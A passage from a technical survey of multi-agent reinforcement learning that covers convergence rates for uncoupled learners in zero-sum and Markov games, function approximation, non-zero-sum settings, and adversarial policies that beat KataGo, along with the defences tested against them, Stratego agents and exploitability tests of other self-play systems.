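| Cai and colleagues, general games | Nothing | Average gap at visited states | t^(−1/10) |
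| Zhang | Every policy pair reaches every state within L steps | Current policies | t^(−1/4) |
| Ouhamma and Kamgarpour | One policy with bounded reaching and mixing times | An approximate equilibrium | Polynomial |

All of these results require both players to run the same kind of algorithm. Some also give a guarantee against other opponents. Zhang's learner approaches a best response if the opponent's policy converges, a property this literature calls rationality. Rationality follows from convergence to equilibrium, because a fixed opponent in effect has only one action, and an equilibrium of that reduced game is a best response. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent whose policy never converges.

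### Why current play converges more slowly than averages

Fiegel and colleagues prove that uncoupled methods converge more slowly when their current policies, and not only their average policies, must converge. In matrix games, the average policies of two Exp3-style learners reach a duality gap of order T^(−1/2). If the current policies must converge with high probability, no uncoupled method can guarantee a gap smaller than order T^(−1/4).

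Their proof uses this game, where ε lies between −1/12 and 1/12:

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays 1** | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| **Learner plays 2** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The opponent's Nash policy is the even mix for every ε. The learner's Nash policy plays action 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 2/3 when ε = 1/12 and 2/5 when ε = −1/12. Therefore, unless the learner finds out the sign of ε, its policy stays exploitable by an amount proportional to |ε|.

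Suppose the opponent plays action 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. The learner's action 1 then earns, on average,

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε,

and its action 2 earns 1/2 − δ/3. The unknown ε appears only in the product δε. If the opponent plays its Nash policy, δ is 0 and the rewards contain no information about ε at all. An opponent that approaches equilibrium becomes steadily less informative.

To detect an effect of size δε in noisy rewards, the learner needs about 1/(δε)² rounds. With ε = 0.01, that is 40,000 rounds if the opponent always plays action 1 (δ = 1/2), and 100 million if the opponent stays within 0.01 of its Nash mix.

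The exponent 1/4 follows from this. Suppose both players' gaps shrink as t^(−a). The opponent's δ must then be at most of order t^(−a), and by round T the learner must be able to detect an ε of order T^(−a). The information it has collected is of order

T × (T^(−a))² × (T^(−a))² = T^(1−4a),

which is enough only if a is at most 1/4. Averages escape this limit because the opponent may keep δ large in every round, as long as its deviations cancel over time. The information is then of order Tε², and the learner can detect an ε of order T^(−1/2).

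The argument depends on the opponent's actions being hidden. If the learner saw them, it could estimate each entry of the matrix separately, and an opponent that mixes evenly would give it plenty of data on both columns. Fiegel and colleagues note that a rate of T^(−1/2) is then possible for current play too, provided the players use every action in a sizeable fraction of the rounds.

The achievable rate also depends on how one measures convergence. If only the expected gap has to be small, the best possible rate is T^(−1/3), and Fiegel and colleagues reach it. Their players draw a common random number beforehand to fix the rounds in which both explore, and otherwise play their best current estimates. If they explore in a share T^(−1/3) of the rounds, exploration adds T^(−1/3) to the average gap. It also provides T^(2/3) rounds of data, which gives an estimation error of T^(−1/3). But the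 gap in an exploring round can be large, so the players must explore less under a criterion that penalises large gaps more heavily.

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) attains a convergence rate of T^(−1/4) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. Its regulariser grows steeply as the probability of any action approaches zero, which keeps every action's probability positive. Zhang uses the same kind of regulariser for Markov games, and since a matrix game is a Markov game with one state, his rate is also the best possible in t.

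#### Playing the average

Another route to convergence is to play the averages themselves. In Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, each player runs a regret-minimising algorithm in the background but plays the average of that algorithm's outputs so far. The background algorithm needs to know how its actions would do against the opponent's latest output y_t, whereas the player faces only the average ȳ_t. Linearity allows the player to recover the missing payoffs:

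G y_t = t·Gȳ_t − (t−1)·Gȳ_{t−1}.

If the players see exact payoffs for all their actions, the conversion makes the current policies converge as fast as the averages did. If they see only the rewards they collect, multiplying by t also magnifies their estimation errors. They then have to keep playing each average policy for a long phase to measure its payoffs accurately, which slows the convergence rate to T^(−1/5).

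*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion when players choose from a continuous convex set. Phase t lasts about t³ rounds, so t phases take about t⁴/4 rounds, and a gap of order 1/t after t phases is a gap of order T^(−1/4) after T rounds. The players observe the exact expected payoff of the mixes they choose, without sampling noise, so the result is not directly comparable with the others. The conversion relies on payoffs being linear in each player's strategy, which they are not in Markov games, as the two-room example showed.

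A learner that cares only about its own reward has little reason to prefer a method that converges. In a matrix game, a duality gap of order t^(−1/4) in every round limits a player's total shortfall from the minimax value to order T^(3/4) over T rounds, and this guarantee holds only when the opponent runs the same method. Exp3 limits the shortfall to order √T against any opponent. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 42,000 and 1,000 points. The 2023 method of Cai and colleagues has a guarantee against arbitrary opponents in matrix games, but it allows average regret of order T^(−1/8), which gives a total of about 178,000 points over the same run.

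## What the guarantees say about multi-agent learning in practice

The regret bounds hold against very general opponents, but only in a narrow class of games. They require few enough states to visit repeatedly, a state that both players see, rules that never change, known limits on quantities such as the diameter, and payoffs that sum to zero. Most real applications violate several of these assumptions. Researchers have relaxed some of them, but usually by adding other assumptions.

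### Replacing the table with features

The bounds for tables grow with the number of states. In a large game, the learner will never see most states even once, so it has to apply what it learns in one state to others. Linear function approximation is the simplest way to do this. Chen, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known functions:

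P_h(s′|s,a,b) = θ₁φ₁(s′|s,a,b) + ⋯ + θ_dφ_d(s′|s,a,b).

The learner knows the functions φ and has to find the weights θ for each step h. For example, a designer might have ten traffic simulators and believe that real traffic is some mixture of them. The learner then has to find ten weights per step, however many states there are.

For any value function V, the expected future value PV(s,a,b) is a weighted sum of the values that the ten simulators predict, always with the same weights. Each observed V(s′) is therefore a noisy measurement of a known combination of the weights, so linear regression can recover the weights. One observation improves the estimates in every state. The optimism bonus is large where the data so far provide little information about the relevant combination.

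The regret over T total steps is Õ(dH√T), and Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. Xie and colleagues had earlier obtained Õ(√(d³H³T)) for a related linear model. When d = H = 10, the factor multiplying √T is 100 in the Õ(dH√T) bound and 1,000 in the earlier one.

The result requires that the features φ describe the game exactly and that the learner know the rewards in advance. The learner also controls both players, and regret is the sum of duality gaps, so the guarantee is for self-play. Xie et al. also analyze a learner that controls one player and competes with the minimax value, but that learner must see the opponent's actions. Without the opponent's action b, it cannot compute the features φ(s,a,b) that its regression needs.

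A designer who doubts the features can use a full table instead, which is a special case of both models. But the feature dimension d is then SAB in the model of Xie's group and S²AB in that of Chen and colleagues, so the advantage of using features disappears. Arora's 2026 result allows hidden actions and much more general models, but only for opponents that react in a regular way.

### Hidden states, changing rules and unknown limits

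In many games the players do not see the same state. A poker player sees only their own hand, and a negotiator does not know the other side's limit. The Bellman equations then fail in their simple form, which assumes that the value of a position depends only on how the players will act from there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value also depends on past policies, because these determine what each player should believe about the hidden information. The value of a large bet in poker, for instance, depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with a weak hand.

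Changing rules are easier to handle, at least in theory. Suppose the weather changes road conditions unpredictably from day to day. A learner that cannot see its opponent's actions can treat the weather as part of the opponent, whose action then includes the choice of rules. V-OL's bound does not depend on the number of opponent actions, so it stays the same. But the benchmark falls to what the learner could guarantee if the weather were as bad as possible at every step.

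The learner can also easily do without some of the required knowledge. V-OL's forgetting rate depends on the number of episodes K, but Tian and colleagues note that a standard doubling trick removes the need to know K. The learner restarts with K set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which multiplies a K^(2/3) bound by at most about 2.7. DONQ-learning needs an upper bound on the diameter, which is harder to supply because the diameter depends on how quickly the learner could recover from its worst mistake against a hostile opponent.

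### Payoffs that do not sum to zero

Suppose two players each choose action 1 or 2, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The learner can guarantee itself 0.5 per round on average by choosing evenly at random. It cannot guarantee more, because a hostile partner could do the same. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each per round. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that chooses evenly at random has an expected Nash-value regret of zero but earns, on average, only half of what was available.

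The even mix also makes cooperation impossible. Even if the partner always plays 1, both still earn 0.5 on average. A learner that keeps an estimate for every pair of actions, as Q-OL does, can get stuck this way. It solves the matrix as if the partner were hostile, so once it has tried all four pairs many times, it keeps mixing almost evenly even if the partner always plays 1. Exp3 doesn't use the matrix, but it finds that action 1 earns more and switches to it.

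Low external regret rules out this failure against a steady partner, but not in general. If both players mix evenly, each action earns 0.5, so neither player has external regret, and their policies form a Nash equilibrium. Policy regret would measure the loss if the partner were willing to copy the learner's last choice.

A perfect opponent in a zero-sum game allows the learner no more than the minimax value, but a partner in the coordination game benefits from allowing more. Better targets for such games, such as a Nash equilibrium, are harder to reach. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), computing a Nash equilibrium takes polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games but is PPAD-hard in general games, which is strong evidence that no fast method exists for the general case.

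### Several opponents treated as one

Tian and colleagues treat all the other players as a single opponent. This doesn't change what the learner observes or the rewards it receives, so the same V-OL bound holds whatever the other players' goals are. The learner also doesn't have to compute an equilibrium among the players, which is a hard problem.

However, the benchmark assumes that the other players coordinate against the learner. Tian and colleagues note that it is never higher than what the learner would earn at a Nash equilibrium of the real game. It can be lower than that payoff even if all the other players are hostile, because separate opponents may be unable to coordinate. Suppose the learner and two opponents each choose 1 or 2. The learner loses if both opponents match its choice and wins otherwise.

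- If the opponents share a secret coin toss, they can both play 1 or both play 2. Either action then wins half the time, and the minimax value is 1/2.
- If they toss separate fair coins, they both match the learner only a quarter of the time, so it wins three times in four. No other pair of independent mixes can hold both of the learner's actions below 3/4.

A learner that wins half its games against opponents who cannot coordinate meets the benchmark, even though in every round one of its actions would have won at least three quarters of the time. Grouping the other players into one opponent also discards all information about their interests, so in the coordination game the learner cannot tell a partner who wants to help from an enemy.

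### Experiments on small games

Few experiments have tested the regret algorithms themselves. Tian and colleagues prove results about V-OL and Q-OL but do not simulate them. The most direct test of this kind of guarantee is by O'Donoghue and colleagues, who tested UCB and Exp3 against hostile opponents in single-state games.

A test of ordinary length would provide little evidence about some of the bounds. DONQ-learning's guarantee becomes informative only after about 5 × 10⁸ steps in a game with five states, and the √K algorithm for hidden actions needs computation exponential in the number of states.

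In September 2026, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* tested its algorithm on four small games that are not zero-sum, with every player running a copy. Each player changes its policy more slowly at early steps than at later ones, so that later decisions have time to adapt.

| Game | Players | Steps | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 2 | 2 | Both want to match but prefer different actions |
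| Routing | 2 | 3 | Choosing the same road causes congestion |
| Public goods | 3 | 2 | Contributing is costly but helps everyone |
| Transition trap | 2 | 3 | A cheap shortcut raises the risk of a bad state |

The study used two kinds of feedback. With full feedback, each player learned the exact value of each of its actions in every state after every episode, and the players ran for 1,000 episodes. With partial feedback, each player saw only the states, its own actions and its own costs, so it kept each policy for a block of 500 episodes to estimate those values. This experiment ran for 1,000 blocks, or 500,000 episodes, and the study repeated it 20 times.

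The study measured the largest reduction in average loss per episode that any player could have achieved by using a single alternative policy throughout. This gap, which is zero at a coarse correlated equilibrium, fell in all four games under both kinds of feedback. The study plots the gaps but does not tabulate them.

The bound in the theorem behind the algorithm is too loose to explain how quickly the gap fell. With the settings of the full-feedback experiment, the bound for the battle of the sexes is about 489 after 1,000 episodes, but the gap in a two-step game cannot exceed 2. These games also pose no exploration problem, because every state is reached with probability at least 5% whatever the players do. Finally, a small gap does not guarantee a good result. In the coordination game, two players who always choose each action with equal probability have a gap of zero.

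A further experiment used a zero-sum game with two states and γ = 0.9, whose minimax value can be calculated from a formula. The average value of the players' policies quickly approached the minimax value. Both players ran the same algorithm, so this does not show how either would do against an opponent trying to exploit it.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

The relevant measure for large self-play systems is exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain beyond the minimax value. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' faults but are easy to exploit themselves. A linear program can find the best response exactly in a small game, but in a large one researchers have to train an adversary. The adversary's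 gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might gain more.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The adversary was trained with a similar method but played only against frozen copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network during its own search but could not see the network's weights. It started from random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

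The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into passing too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule to KataGo against such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using 14% of KataGo's training computation. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move just before it.

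The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary does not play Go well and loses to amateurs, much as in rock, paper, scissors. People can also copy the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

#### Three defences

KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered with further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested adversaries against later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. First, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case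 the network's design caused the weakness.

The table shows how newly trained or retrained adversaries did. Search is the number of positions that the defending program explored per move.

| Program under attack | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
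| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, in that attacks took more compute and some worked only when the defender searched little. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Still, none of the defences removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but the program did not learn the general idea that makes these rings easy for people to handle. They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which another adversary exploited by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. That adversary won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

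A perfect player that took Black and White equally often would win at least half of its games. A program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent is therefore almost as exploitable as possible, even if it beats every professional. Self-play did not reveal this weakness because an opponent that plays like KataGo is unlikely to build such positions. The learner that settled on Paper against an opponent who always played Rock had the same problem. A program's win rate is an average over the opponents it has met, so it doesn't show how the program would do against its worst opponent, which is what a worst-case guarantee covers.

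### Games with hidden information

Both Go papers suggest that other training methods may be more robust, including those that aim directly for a Nash equilibrium. The leading example was DeepNash, which learned Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how DeepNash combined self-play with a regularisation method designed to approach an equilibrium. DeepNash reached human expert level without search, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among expert players on the Gravon platform.

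Sokota and colleagues achieved a stronger result with Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the main self-play run used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash's.

Ataraxos gradually weakens its pull towards random play, as the convergent learners of Cai and colleagues do, and gradually makes its updates smaller too. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the policy became less random too early and was often easy to exploit.

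The match against Niemeijer was a better test of robustness than most. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win and draw. But 20 games give a person much less chance to find a flaw than an adversary gets in thousands of GPU-days of training. Wang and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited KataGo's weaknesses during years of use by enthusiasts and professionals.

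Ataraxos could have its own weaknesses against unusual opponents. During a game, it guesses the hidden pieces and uses its own network to simulate both players' moves, as if the opponent played the way it does. If the opponent plays very differently, both the guesses and the simulated moves could be wrong. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the guessing network during training to help it cope with such opponents.

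The same strengths and limits appear in other games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs to play a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These results show that the agent is very strong against people, but its loss rates of 26% and 36% against these two players do not measure how often it would lose to an opponent trained to beat it.

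Results vary when researchers train such opponents. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, in a small three-player version of the game. Trained exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. Training made Solly harder to exploit, at least for this type of exploiter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a similar test on the video game Street Fighter. Exploiters succeeded about 94% of the time against an agent from league training, in which agents train against a varied population of opponents. Both Go papers had named this kind of method as a promising defence.

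### Why these results do not test the theorems

The theory of self-play covers learners that explore every relevant part of the game, so KataGo's defeats do not contradict it. KataGo's network extrapolates from familiar positions to unfamiliar ones, with no optimism bonus to mark uncertain estimates, and it gave ring positions values that were confident but wrong.

The attacks also did not match the conditions for the regret bounds. In each evaluation, the defending program's network stayed fixed, so it could lose in the same way indefinitely, whereas a regret-minimising learner keeps changing its policy. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while an adversary is learning to beat it, which would be closer to the regret setting.

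Even then, the tabular bounds would not be useful at this scale. V-OL's guarantee is informative only when the number of episodes exceeds H³SA. With fewer episodes, the bound would hold even if the learner lost every game. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible piece configurations and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so no realistic number of games would be enough.

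For the same reason, the success of these systems does not confirm the theorems. They use neural networks without the bonuses and learning rates that the proofs require, and their results come mostly from games against people or other programs. A counterexample to a regret bound must satisfy the theorem's assumptions, as the three-step game does for Q-OL's stated bound.
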